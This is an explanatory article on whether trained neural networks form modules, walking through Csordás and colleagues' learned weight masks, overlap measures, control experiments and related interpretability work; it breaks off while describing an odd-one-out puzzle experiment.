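# Specialization without reuse in subnetworks found by differentiable weight masks

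## What it means for a trained network to have modules

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large collection of initially random numbers until its answers come out right. Engineers divide ordinary software into parts with separate jobs and reuse a part wherever its job comes up. Nobody divides the inside of a typical neural network this way, so any division of labour forms on its own during training. Researchers who study modularity in trained networks ask whether such a division forms, and of what kind.

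A network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection multiplies the activity it carries by a number called its weight. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … adds up the results and has the activity f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, the last delivers the output, and the hidden layers lie between them. A network learns by changing its weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a critique of networks as models of the mind, points out that the weights are a network's only form of memory.

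Four network designs recur in this research. In a feedforward network, activity passes once through the layers from input to output, and each layer has its own weights. A convolutional network, common in image recognition, applies one small set of weights at every position of a picture. An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at each step, and carries forward an internal state controlled by units called gates. A Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes all positions of a sequence at once and uses an operation called attention to let each position draw information from the others. Its layers normally have separate weights. Some sharing is therefore built in, such as a convolutional network's use of the same weights across a picture. The interesting case is sharing that a design allows but does not require.

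### Clusters of connections and parts with a job

A module can be defined by a network's wiring alone. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a trained network as a graph in which neurons are the nodes and the absolute values of the weights are the connection strengths. A module is then a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest of the network. The paper's algorithm splits a network into twelve groups and scores the split. For each group, it divides the strength of the connections leaving the group by the summed connection strength of its members, then adds the twelve results. Each group contributes at most 1, so the score cannot exceed 12, and a low score means well-separated clusters. Untrained networks for classifying handwritten digits scored between 10.2 and 10.4. Training lowered the score in almost every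 condition.

This definition doesn't refer to data or to what any group computes, so a cluster may or may not perform a distinct function. Filan and colleagues tested the link between clustering and function with images of two digits side by side. In one version the label was the sum of the two digits (modulo 10), so a network could benefit from processing the halves separately before combining them. In the other version both halves showed the same digit. They expected more clustering in the first version, but the results were mixed. Networks trained on the sums were more clustered relative to copies of themselves with shuffled weights, but their raw clustering scores were no better.

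*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) studies a network made of two blocks of 25 neurons, each with its own digit to recognize, and varies p, the fraction of possible connections between the blocks that are present. Q, a standard index of structural modularity, equals (1 − p) / 2(1 + p) for this network. It is 0 when the blocks are fully interconnected and approaches 0.5 as the connections between them disappear. A Q of 0.4, which counts as very modular, leaves about one in nine of those connections in place. Even above that value, the blocks specialized only weakly in their own digits on three different measures, and specialization rose sharply only near the maximum Q. Although this is a toy network, it shows that separate wiring does not guarantee separate function.

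Modules can also be defined by function. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a system has some functional specialization if a particular function consistently draws on only part of it, and it may count as modular if this pattern is very pronounced. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber made this idea precise for individual weights in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), presented at ICLR 2021. They define a module as the set of weights that a trained network needs to perform one target function, which can be an operation, such as addition, or a subset of the training data. Those weights, run as a network of their own, form a subnetwork. To find it, they learn a weight mask, which has a zero or one for each weight to remove or keep it, while the weights themselves stay frozen.

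The labels are not settled. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) groups Csordás and colleagues with Filan and colleagues under the structural approaches because both define modules in terms of weights. But Csordás and colleagues find every mask by training on a task, while Filan and colleagues' clustering algorithm never runs the network on one.

Most earlier methods grouped units, but Csordás and colleagues focus on weights because, they argue, a unit can be little more than a wire. Suppose that a hidden unit receives x₁ through the weight w₁ and x₂ through the weight w₂. Function A passes its data in as x₁ and leaves x₂ at zero, and function B does the reverse. Both functions use the unit, so a method that counts units would find an overlap. But of the two incoming weights, A depends only on w₁ and B only on w₂, so deleting either weight would not harm the other function. This happens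 in LSTMs, where the current input and the stored state can both control a gate, but each reaches the gating units through its own weights.

### Specialization, reuse and composition

Csordás and colleagues look for two properties. Specialization is the degree to which different functions depend on different weights. Reuse is the degree to which the same weights perform one function that the network needs in several places or tasks. A network that kept a separate set of weights for every request would be perfectly specialized but would reuse nothing. If every weight took part in everything, the network would share its weights widely but have no specialization, so it would not be modular by their definition.

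Both properties are matters of degree, and for most tasks nobody knows how much sharing is enough. So Csordás and colleagues prefer, where they can, to judge by what stops working when they remove weights, and they rely less on how many weights are shared. If removing the weights for addition destroys addition but leaves multiplication intact, the network doesn't need those weights to multiply, whatever the ideal overlap may be.

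Specialization is attractive because when two functions use disjoint weights, further training on one cannot damage the other. Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic interference.

Composition means feeding the output of one function into another, and it can occur with or without reuse. A network that uses a single adder to compute a + b on one occasion and c + d on another, and delivers each sum as a final answer, reuses the adder but composes nothing. A Transformer that computes a × b × c by multiplying twice needs two multipliers, because the second multiplication depends on the result of the first and so has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights. For a × b + c × d, by contrast, the same layer could in principle produce both products with the same weights, as Csordás and colleagues note.

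### From systematicity to systematic generalization

Fodor and Pylyshyn introduced the idea behind the generalization question. They called linguistic capacities systematic because the ability to understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to the ability to understand certain others. Native English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorized a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, since one can learn any entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that recur in different arrangements. In their view, networks do not necessarily represent such parts, and so do not explain systematicity.

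Machine-learning researchers turned this into a test of performance. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small language of movement commands. A network that has learned "jump", "run" and "run twice" should respond to "jump twice" with two jumps, even if that command was not in its training data. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) describes the ability as recombining known parts and rules. Systematic generalization is correct performance on unseen combinations of known parts that follow known rules.

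Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument was not only about behaviour. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store these as a list of four unrelated entries and handle every sentence correctly, but the list would not explain why it holds all four and not three. In a related point about testing, Hupkes and colleagues argue that any model that handles sequences outside its training set must be recombining something by some rule, and that it is better to ask whether its parts and rules are the ones that underlie the data. Correct answers therefore don't establish which mechanism produced them, which is a good reason to look at the weights.

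Researchers still dispute whether networks have met the original challenge. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported human-like systematicity in networks they trained for it on a changing stream of compositional tasks. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, objected that the test was easier than it looked. When they ignored which word stood for which colour or operation, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of rules that already occurred among the 100,000 training episodes. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model struggled with rules even slightly outside its training range and was unsystematic on many problems within it. Both criticisms concern one training method on small artificial languages, not large language models.

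### The shared multiplier

Csordás and colleagues had two reasons to expect that reuse would matter, which they illustrate with a network that has to compute both a × b and (c + d) × e. If each letter stands for a whole number from 0 to 9, a multiplier used only for a × b has to handle 100 different pairs of operands, while one used for (c + d) × e has to handle 190, because c + d can be anything from 0 to 18. If c and d are equally likely to take any value, their sum exceeds 9 in 45% of cases.

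If one multiplier does both jobs, it trains on the whole range, so it should be able to compute 14 × 3 when a is 14, even though a never went above 9 in training. With two separate multipliers, there is no reason to expect the right answer, because the one that receives a never trained on 14.

A single multiplier also learns from more data than either of two copies would, because it is trained on examples of both expressions instead of just one.

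Sharing the weights helps in this example only if the sum reaches the multiplier in an encoding that also works for plain inputs. The gain in range also depends on the two expressions having different ranges. If c + d had stayed between 0 and 9, both copies would have been trained on the same 100 pairs, and learning multiplication twice would have wasted examples without limiting what either copy could do.

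Csordás and colleagues applied their masks to trained networks and found that the networks tend to use different weights for different functions, though the separation is incomplete. When a task required the same function in two places, such as adding two separate pairs of numbers, the network usually learned that function twice.

They connect this with the failures on new combinations, arguing that systematic generalization requires reuse. A rule stored in one place applies to any input that reaches it, whereas weights that serve only particular combinations don't help with others. If they are right, missing reuse would explain why a network trained on "jump" and "run twice" fails on "jump twice".

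Duplication may explain the failures, but it does not by itself imply them. Two copies of a multiplier, each trained on the full range of numbers, would both multiply new pairs correctly if each had learned multiplication rather than a table of answers. A network with a single shared multiplier could still send it the wrong operands in an unfamiliar expression. So the duplication might cause the failures, or something else might cause both.

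## How a learned weight mask isolates a subnetwork

To tell whether a network has one multiplier or two, researchers have to find the weights that do the multiplying. Even a network with only 100 weights has about 10³⁰ possible masks, too many to try one by one. Csordás and colleagues therefore search for a mask by gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights. It repeatedly changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error. But a mask entry is either 0 or 1 and cannot change slightly, so the algorithm adjusts probabilities instead.

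### Training a mask

The procedure begins with a network trained on its full task, such as adding or multiplying two numbers on request. The researchers freeze its weights, choose a target function, such as addition, and train a mask only on examples of that function. Csordás and colleagues always took these examples from the original training data, so the masked network only has to do what the full network was trained to do.

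Each weight w gets an adjustable number l, called its logit, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

P(keep) = σ(l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−l))

Every logit starts at about 2.197, the natural logarithm of 9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. At each training step the algorithm draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 for each weight and computes

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

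This formula is called the Gumbel-sigmoid. The weight stays in the network for that step if s is greater than 0.5. The temperature τ affects how close s comes to 0 or 1, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1.

For example, consider a weight that still has its initial logit of 2.197, with U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.9. The logarithms of U₁ and U₂ are −0.693 and −0.105. Their ratio is 6.58, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1.884. So s = σ(2.197 − 1.884) = σ(0.313), or about 0.58, and the mask keeps the weight. If U₂ is 0.95 instead, the ratio rises to 13.5, s falls to about 0.40, and the mask removes the weight.

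This weight stays 90% of the time because the condition s > 0.5 simplifies to U₁ > U₂⁹, where the exponent 9 is exp(l). In the example, 0.9⁹ is 0.39, which is below 0.5, and 0.95⁹ is 0.63, which is above it. For a given U₂, the chance that U₁ exceeds U₂⁹ is 1 − U₂⁹, which averages to 1 − 1/10, or 90%, over all values of U₂. The same calculation with any other logit gives σ(l). The temperature doesn't affect the result because it never moves s across 0.5.

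The network needs a definite 0 or 1 for each weight, while gradient descent needs something smooth. The straight-through estimator supplies both:

b = [1(s > 0.5) − s]ₛₜₒₚ + s

Here 1(s > 0.5) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the subscript means that the gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant. When the network runs, the two copies of s cancel, so b is exactly 0 or 1 and the network uses w × b in place of w. When the algorithm computes gradients, it treats b as if it changed with s, so the logit l of a weight that has just been masked out can still receive a gradient. For example, at s = 0.40 the slope of s with respect to l is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. If restoring the weight would reduce the error, its logit rises and the weight becomes more likely to return.

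These gradients are approximate because they are computed with a smooth function in place of a step function. The approximation errors could accumulate across layers in a deep network, but Csordás and colleagues point out that each mask entry acts directly on a weight, so no gradient passes through more than one approximation.

Mask entries must be either 0 or 1 because the mask is only meant to select from the network's existing weights. Allowing any value between 0 and 1 would be easier, but the mask could then shrink weights by arbitrary amounts and change what the network computes.

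So far nothing gets rid of weights that make no difference. The quantity that gradient descent minimizes therefore includes a penalty:

total loss = error on the target function + α·Σl

The sum runs over all the weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every logit down equally. If removing a weight hurts performance on the target function, the error term pushes that weight's logit back up, while the logits of useless weights keep falling. Khanna, Vaidyanath and Velu (2023), in *Differentiable Weight Masks for Domain Transfer*, used the same kind of mask on the last layer of an image classifier and found the penalty crucial for getting a sparse mask, which removes most weights.

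A single random mask gives a noisy gradient, so Csordás and colleagues split each batch of examples into four to eight parts and draw a separate mask for each. On the arithmetic tasks, they trained each mask for 20,000 steps, as long as they had trained the network. After training, the mask becomes deterministic, keeping a weight if σ(l) is above 0.5 and removing it otherwise. Most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold rarely matters. The researchers can then train a new mask for multiplication on the same frozen network.

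Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, use a deterministic alternative called continuous sparsification. Each weight has a trainable number r, and its mask entry is σ(βr). During training, β grows to 200, which turns a soft mask into a nearly binary one. An r of 0.05 gives a mask entry of 0.51 when β is 1 and 0.99995 when β is 200, while an r of −0.05 gives 0.49 and 0.00005. The final mask keeps the weights with positive r. The method avoids the noise of random sampling, but the mask can shrink weights for part of training, which cannot happen with Csordás and colleagues' binary samples.

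### What the masks measure

The first check is the masked network's accuracy. With the addition mask applied, the network should still add. If it can no longer multiply, multiplication needs at least one weight outside the mask, though it may also need weights inside the mask.

The inverted mask addresses this by removing the addition weights and keeping all the others. In the clear-cut case described earlier, the network can then still multiply but no longer add. A failure on both functions is harder to interpret, because they might share most of their weights or only a few that both need. For this reason, Csordás and colleagues note that mask inversion can only analyse entirely disjoint sets of weights.

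They also measure the overlap between masks directly, in two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights two masks share, divided by the number in at least one of them. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) is the number of shared weights divided by the number in the smaller mask. Suppose the addition mask keeps 100 weights, the multiplication mask keeps 380, and they share 80. The union contains 100 + 380 − 80 = 400 weights, so IoU is 80/400 = 0.2, while IoMin is 80/100 = 0.8.

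Four fifths of the addition weights are also used for multiplication, although the IoU of 0.2 makes the two functions look largely separate. The IoU is low mainly because the masks differ so much in size. Even if the multiplication mask contained all 100 addition weights, the IoU would be only 100/380, or 0.26, while IoMin would be 1.

Neither measure accounts for the size of the whole network. In a network of 475 weights, two random selections of 100 and 380 would share 80 weights on average, so an overlap of 80 would not indicate any sharing beyond chance. In a network of 10,000 weights, they would share about four. Csordás and colleagues advise drawing conclusions from overlap only when it is far from a reference value.

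### Choosing the penalty

The strength of the penalty, α, affects the size of the masks and therefore how much they overlap. If α is too low, useless weights stay in every mask. Suppose the two masks above had also each kept the same 200 useless weights. They would contain 300 and 580 weights and share 280, and their IoU would rise from 0.2 to 0.47 even though the network had not changed. An α of zero would be worse because nothing would push useless weights out.

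If α is too high, the masks lose weights that the functions need, and real sharing can disappear. If each of the two masks lost a different half of the 80 shared weights, they would no longer overlap at all. Losing needed weights should lower accuracy on the target function, so Csordás and colleagues use accuracy to set α. They train a mask on the full task and raise α until performance begins to drop, then lower it slightly until performance is adequate again, for example above 95% of the original. They found that the exact value made little difference and that the same setting worked for feedforward networks with layers of 800 and 2,000 units. However, networks that are too small for their task share more weights, and no choice of α corrects for that.

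For each network and target function, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and layers to mask. Among the masks that reached at least 90% accuracy on their own task, they picked the one for which removing its subnetwork did the most damage to the target function relative to the other function. This favours settings that make the network look modular, so their results need a comparison with networks that have learned nothing.

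### Does the mask find a function or create one?

All these readings assume that the function was in the network before anyone trained the mask. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) gave a reason to doubt this in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They took networks with random, untrained weights, which classify images no better than chance, and improved them by removing weights alone.

Zhou and colleagues made their first masks by training a copy of the network, noting which weights ended up large without changing sign, and keeping only those weights in the untrained original. When they also replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign, the networks reached up to 86% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Guessing gives about 10% on both, since each has ten classes. They then learned the masks by gradient descent while the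 random weights stayed frozen, a method very close to the one Csordás and colleagues later used on trained networks. These masks reached 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. With constant weights, and with the surviving weights scaled up to compensate for the missing ones, the best results were 98.0% and 76.5%, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for ordinary training of the same networks. Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is a kind of training.

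Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got similar results on a much harder task. They gave each weight a score, kept the 30% of weights in each layer with the highest scores, and trained only the scores. They found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights inside a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, a large convolutional network. The subnetwork correctly classified 73.3% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. ResNet-34, a smaller network of the same family, does equally well with 21.8 million trained weights.

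The explanation lies in the number of subnetworks. Suppose there are S subnetworks, and a randomly chosen one has a tiny probability q of being close enough to a good network. The chance that none of them is good enough is then roughly (1 − q)ˢ, and S grows so fast with the network's width that this chance becomes negligible. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, which they aren't, but Ramanujan and colleagues offer it only as intuition. In line with this argument, random subnetworks did best on CIFAR-10 when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most subnetworks to choose from.

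If a masked network adds perfectly, that does not prove that the original network contained an adder. If the mask search can build an adder from unrelated weights, two masks with little overlap might only show that the search built two adders in different places.

Csordás and colleagues reply that their networks are trained, not random. Training has tuned the subnetworks to the task, which probably leaves fewer others that do something radically different and still work. Training a mask on familiar examples also doesn't favor a new method, since the mask can do best by selecting the weights that already perform the function. They add that Zhou and colleagues' masks did worse on harder tasks. The ImageNet result weakens this argument about difficulty, although it took a very large network, and the masked random network still fell short of the 78.1% that the same architecture reaches with trained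 weights.

Csordás and colleagues tested their reply by applying finished masks to only about half of a network's layers, either the early or the late ones. If masking had changed how the network computes, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy dropped only slightly in almost every case. The tests covered a Transformer on the SCAN commands, a small image classifier, and LSTM and feedforward networks on arithmetic.

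The exception was a large feedforward network, with four layers of 2,000 units, that had to add two separate pairs of numbers. When the researchers masked its early layers, accuracy fell noticeably but stayed far above chance. A version with layers of 800 units behaved like the other networks. The researchers suspect that the large network solves the problem along several parallel pathways, and that the mask cut some of these off halfway, leaving the remaining halves to feed errors into the output.

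This is good evidence that masked and unmasked layers exchange compatible signals where they meet. It is weaker evidence about the computation inside each half, which a mask could still have rerouted.

Inverting the mask gives some further protection against mistaking an adder built by the search for one the network already uses. If the search had built an adder out of weights that the network normally uses for other things, removing those weights should not destroy addition in particular. Selective damage is therefore better evidence than good performance by the masked network. Lepori and colleagues used an even more direct control, training the same masks on untrained networks. Some of their trained networks gave results that did not differ significantly from those of the random ones.

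The masks might also depend on chance, because the algorithm samples random masks and sees the data in random order. Csordás and colleagues checked this on ten small image classifiers. For each classifier, they picked ten random pairs of CIFAR-10 classes as target functions and trained two masks per pair. The two masks had a mean IoU of 93.26%, so the algorithm is highly repeatable, at least on these networks. But the two masks for each pair start from the same probabilities on the same frozen weights, so the algorithm may consistently miss other subnetworks that would have worked.

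Finally, since the masks so often selected separate weights, Csordás and colleagues had to show that the method could detect shared ones. They trained a feedforward network to compute a + b and c + d on separate inputs and outputs. Then they copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the hidden layers received the same kind of signal from both pairs and couldn't distinguish them. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. So when the masks for an unedited network don't overlap, it isn't because the method can't detect sharing.

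In the first and last layers, the masks remained entirely separate even after the copying. The weights there had identical values but were different connections. The method identifies weights by their position, so it counts two exact copies of an adder as two adders. This is the right way to count when measuring reuse, because further training could change one copy without changing the other.

### Spare copies and competing subnetworks

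The controls make it unlikely that the masks create functions the network lacks, but a mask may still find only one of several subnetworks that can perform the same function. Because the penalty discourages unnecessary weights, the mask tends to leave out a spare copy of a function even if the full network uses it.

Csordás and colleagues found signs of spare subnetworks in the networks that add two pairs of numbers. They removed the weights selected for one of the sums from the hidden layers only, leaving the input and output layers intact. Accuracy stayed at around 90% on both sums. When they also restricted the input and output layers to the connections in the full-task mask, feedforward networks solved the removed sum only 7% to 8% of the time. The hidden layers therefore seem to contain other routes to the answer that depend on input and output connections the full-task mask had discarded.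 Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network holds an ensemble of subnetworks, but leave the cause open.

Spare copies can make a network appear to share less than it does. Suppose a network has two adders, and either can compute both a + b and c + d. If the mask for a + b keeps one adder and the mask for c + d keeps the other, the masks show no overlap, even though each adder can serve both sums. Redundancy can also cause the final threshold to remove too much. In one LSTM that Csordás and colleagues trained on SCAN, so many connections from the words to the hidden layer were interchangeable that each had a low probability of being kept, and the threshold removed the whole layer. They fixed this by representing the words with shorter vectors.

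In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the subnetworks that can explain the same behaviour, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. They borrow the term identifiability from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if only one candidate meets the criteria for a valid explanation. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, where a circuit is any subset of units and connections that links input to output. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

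Méloux and colleagues also found an average of 535.8 consistent ways per circuit to read the activity of its units as intermediate logical operations, such as AND and OR. That makes more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and reading, most of them incompatible with each other. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of combinations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the count left out the denser circuits. The number fell when a network had to learn up to four logical functions at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity.

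These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a very different one. Training weight masks with the penalty α amounts to essentially the same choice. The masks' high repeatability is compatible with these results, because an algorithm can return the same answer every time even when many others are valid. Different circuit-finding methods, by contrast, can give different results for the same language model.

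Some alternative subnetworks matter more than others for the question of reuse. If two disjoint subnetworks can each perform a function alone, removing one should leave the function working, and testing with the inverted mask would show this. If removal destroys the function, no subnetwork outside the mask can perform it alone. The mask may still include weights that another valid subnetwork doesn't need.

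### Functions spread over the same weights

A binary mask has to keep or remove a weight as a whole. But one weight can contribute to two functions that are otherwise independent. Consider two inputs and two outputs joined by four weights:

y₁ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂
y₂ = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

Suppose that the layer's input for function A is two equal numbers, such as (3, 3), which it must double, and its input for function B is two opposite numbers, such as (3, −3), which it must leave unchanged. The layer does both, turning (3, 3) into (6, 6) and leaving (3, −3) as it is. Removing any one of the four weights would give wrong answers for both functions, so the masks for A and B would overlap completely.

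The same layer can be written as a sum of two parts:

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂)
y₂ = (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)

The terms with x₁ + x₂ compute all of A and vanish for B, and those with x₁ − x₂ do the reverse. Deleting either set of terms would therefore leave the other function intact. This makes A and B separate, but selecting whole weights cannot isolate one from the other.

Networks can represent more features than they have units by assigning the features to overlapping directions of activity, which is called superposition. When functions mix in this way, masks make them appear to share more than they do. Superposition can therefore hide specialization, but it cannot explain why two masks barely overlap.

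Parameter decomposition tries to recover parts like the two in the example. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original, with each component as simple as possible and only a few active on any input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps these requirements but, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), makes the search more practical by using rank-one pieces and learning to predict which of them matter. A rank-one piece reads the activity along one direction and writes the result along another, as each part of the example does.

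A weight mask has to pass only one test, which is that the network still works when everything outside the mask is removed. But two parts outside the mask might cancel each other out, so they would seem unnecessary when removed together even though removing either one alone does damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter test to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They require the model to keep working when they remove any combination of the supposedly unneeded parts, wholly or partly. They cannot try every combination, so during training they test random ones and also search for those that do the most damage.

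The method split the model's 24 weight matrices, leaving out the ones that convert words to and from numbers, into 38,912 rank-one pieces. The model used about 10,000 of these, and needed an average of 205 at any one position in a text. Unlike a weight mask, which is specific to one target function chosen in advance, this method identifies the pieces that matter at each position, so in principle it could show that different tasks use the same piece without anyone first specifying what that piece does.

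The decomposition is still approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that their method marked as needed, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. A search for harmful combinations of pieces also broke the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between its predictions and the original model's, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable. They also saw signs that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activity was strongly positive along the piece's input direction and the other when it was strongly negative.

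## Specialization: different subnetworks for different functions

To look for specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained each network to both add and multiply two numbers from 0 to 99, with two extra inputs specifying which operation to perform. The network outputs only the last two digits of the answer. For 47 and 36, it should output 83 when adding and 92 when multiplying, since the product is 1,692. Each input digit is represented by ten inputs, one for each possible value, so the network has 42 inputs, including the two for the operation, and 20 outputs.

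Addition and multiplication use the same inputs for the numbers and the same outputs. This favours shared weights from the start, so any separation between the two operations has to develop during training.

The feedforward network had five layers of 2,000 units. The LSTM had a state of 256 numbers, received the same input three times, and gave its answer after the third. Once the networks could do both operations almost perfectly, the researchers trained a mask for each operation.

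In both designs, the two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that some of the shared weights may form a switch that selects the operation. The overlap is probably also partly due to both operations reading the same digits and writing to the same outputs. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) studied a network with separate outputs for five arithmetic rules in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. They found sharing mainly in the early layers and specialization in the deeper ones. This pattern was stronger when training penalized the use of many weights.

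The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. Multiplication requires more computation. The tens digit of 47 × 36 depends on three products of digits (7 × 6, 4 × 6 and 7 × 3), while the tens digit of 47 + 36 needs only 4 + 3 and a carry. The difference in mask size alone keeps the IoU low, so seeing what stops working is more informative. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

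| Weights in use | Feedforward, addition | Feedforward, multiplication | LSTM, addition | LSTM, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition mask only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| All except the addition mask | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication mask only | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Each mask isolates its own operation almost perfectly. With only the addition mask applied, the network gets every sum right and hardly any products, and the multiplication mask does the reverse. So each operation needs some weights that the other can do without, but these might be very few, since removing only the weights that select multiplication would be enough to produce the zero in the table.

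The inverted masks are a harder test. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs one function but spares another, and damage elsewhere does the opposite. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls this the gold standard for establishing modularity. The feedforward network shows only half of this pattern. Removing the addition weights cuts addition to 13% but leaves multiplication at 69%, whereas removing the multiplication weights cuts addition to 20% and multiplication to 17%. The multiplication mask, which is the larger of the two, evidently contains many weights that are necessary for addition.

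The LSTM shows neither half of this pattern. Without its addition weights, it gets only 6% of products right, where random guessing would get about 1%. A failure on both functions does not show how much the two operations share.

The two designs also make different mistakes when asked to perform one operation with the other's mask in place. With the addition mask, the feedforward network tends to add when asked to multiply, so it would answer 83 for 47 × 36. The LSTM tends to give a number that is neither the sum nor the product. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the LSTM's two operations are more intertwined. The feedforward network's mistakes are consistent with each operation having its own working pathway and the mask leaving only one of them open.

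This comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture, because the LSTM was also much smaller, and networks short of capacity share more weights. Using a larger LSTM would not easily fix this, since increasing its state made it overfit, or fit its training examples at the expense of new ones. Csordás and colleagues see some tendency for networks to use different weights for different operations, but they doubt that the separation is clean enough to prevent catastrophic interference.

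### Weights that serve one class of image

Image classifiers seem less likely to show specialization, because researchers generally expect a convolutional network to recognize all its classes from a shared set of features. Csordás and colleagues tested this on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include airplanes, birds, cats and trucks. They trained a control mask on all ten classes and then ten more masks, each with a different class left out of the training examples. If a weight helps only with airplanes, training a mask without airplanes should remove it.

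Such a mask would also cut the connections to the "airplane" output, so the network could never give that answer, whatever its earlier layers detected. The researchers therefore reused the output layer's mask from the control and kept it fixed. Any drop in performance on airplanes must then come from the layers that detect features.

In a simple network with four convolutional layers, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60%, depending on the class, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. The drop was close to 100% in a ResNet-110, a 110-layer convolutional network that classifies 93% of images correctly when intact.

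The simple network was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Without dropout, the losses were roughly 30% to 40% smaller. Csordás and colleagues note that Filan and colleagues, who cluster networks by their wiring, had also linked dropout to more modular networks. One might have expected dropout to make networks less modular, since it encourages them to spread their work.

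The mistakes show that the classes still have features in common. When the airplane weights are removed, the network mistakes airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Trucks and cars are closely related in the same way. Removing the weights specific to cats improves accuracy on dogs, and vice versa. The confusions were similar in all the networks tested, so they probably reflect the images more than the architecture. A class therefore seems to depend on both shared features and some weights of its own.

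The size of the losses may exaggerate how exclusive those weights are. When the mask is trained without airplanes, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so training can reduce the error by removing weights that push birds toward "airplane", even if those weights also help slightly to recognize birds. Removing the cat weights improved performance on dogs, as this explanation would predict. Some of the loss would then come from suppressing the missing class, not just from removing weights that the other nine classes don't use.

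### Subroutines inside a single task

Addition and multiplication were separate tasks. Each example required one of them, and the network received a signal indicating which. Lepori and colleagues instead asked whether a network separates the parts of a single task when it is never trained on either part alone.

Lepori and colleagues studied networks that solved odd-one-out puzzles, in which three of four pictures follow a rule and the network has to find the one that doesn't. One rule required two shapes, one inside the other and touching it. A network could learn separate detectors for "inside" and "contact" and combine their results, or it could learn a single template for pictures with both properties. Lepori and colleagues call the first solution structurally compositional. Two other rules combined "inside" or "contact" with the number of shapes.

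The network turns each picture into a list of numbers and picks the picture whose list is least similar to the others. After training it on the combined rule, Lepori and colleagues froze its weights and trained a mask for "inside" on new puzzles. In each puzzle, three pictures show one shape inside another, whether or not the shapes touch, and the fourth does not.

They then tested the resulting subnetwork on two sets of puzzles. In each puzzle, three of the four pictures show one shape inside another and touching it. The odd picture lacks only "inside" in one set and only "contact" in the other. Guessing gives 25% accuracy. A subnetwork for "inside" should do well when "inside" decides the answer and badly when "contact" does. The full network with that subnetwork removed should show the opposite pattern. If the network had learned only a template, neither the subnetwork nor the remaining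 network should do better on one set than on the other.

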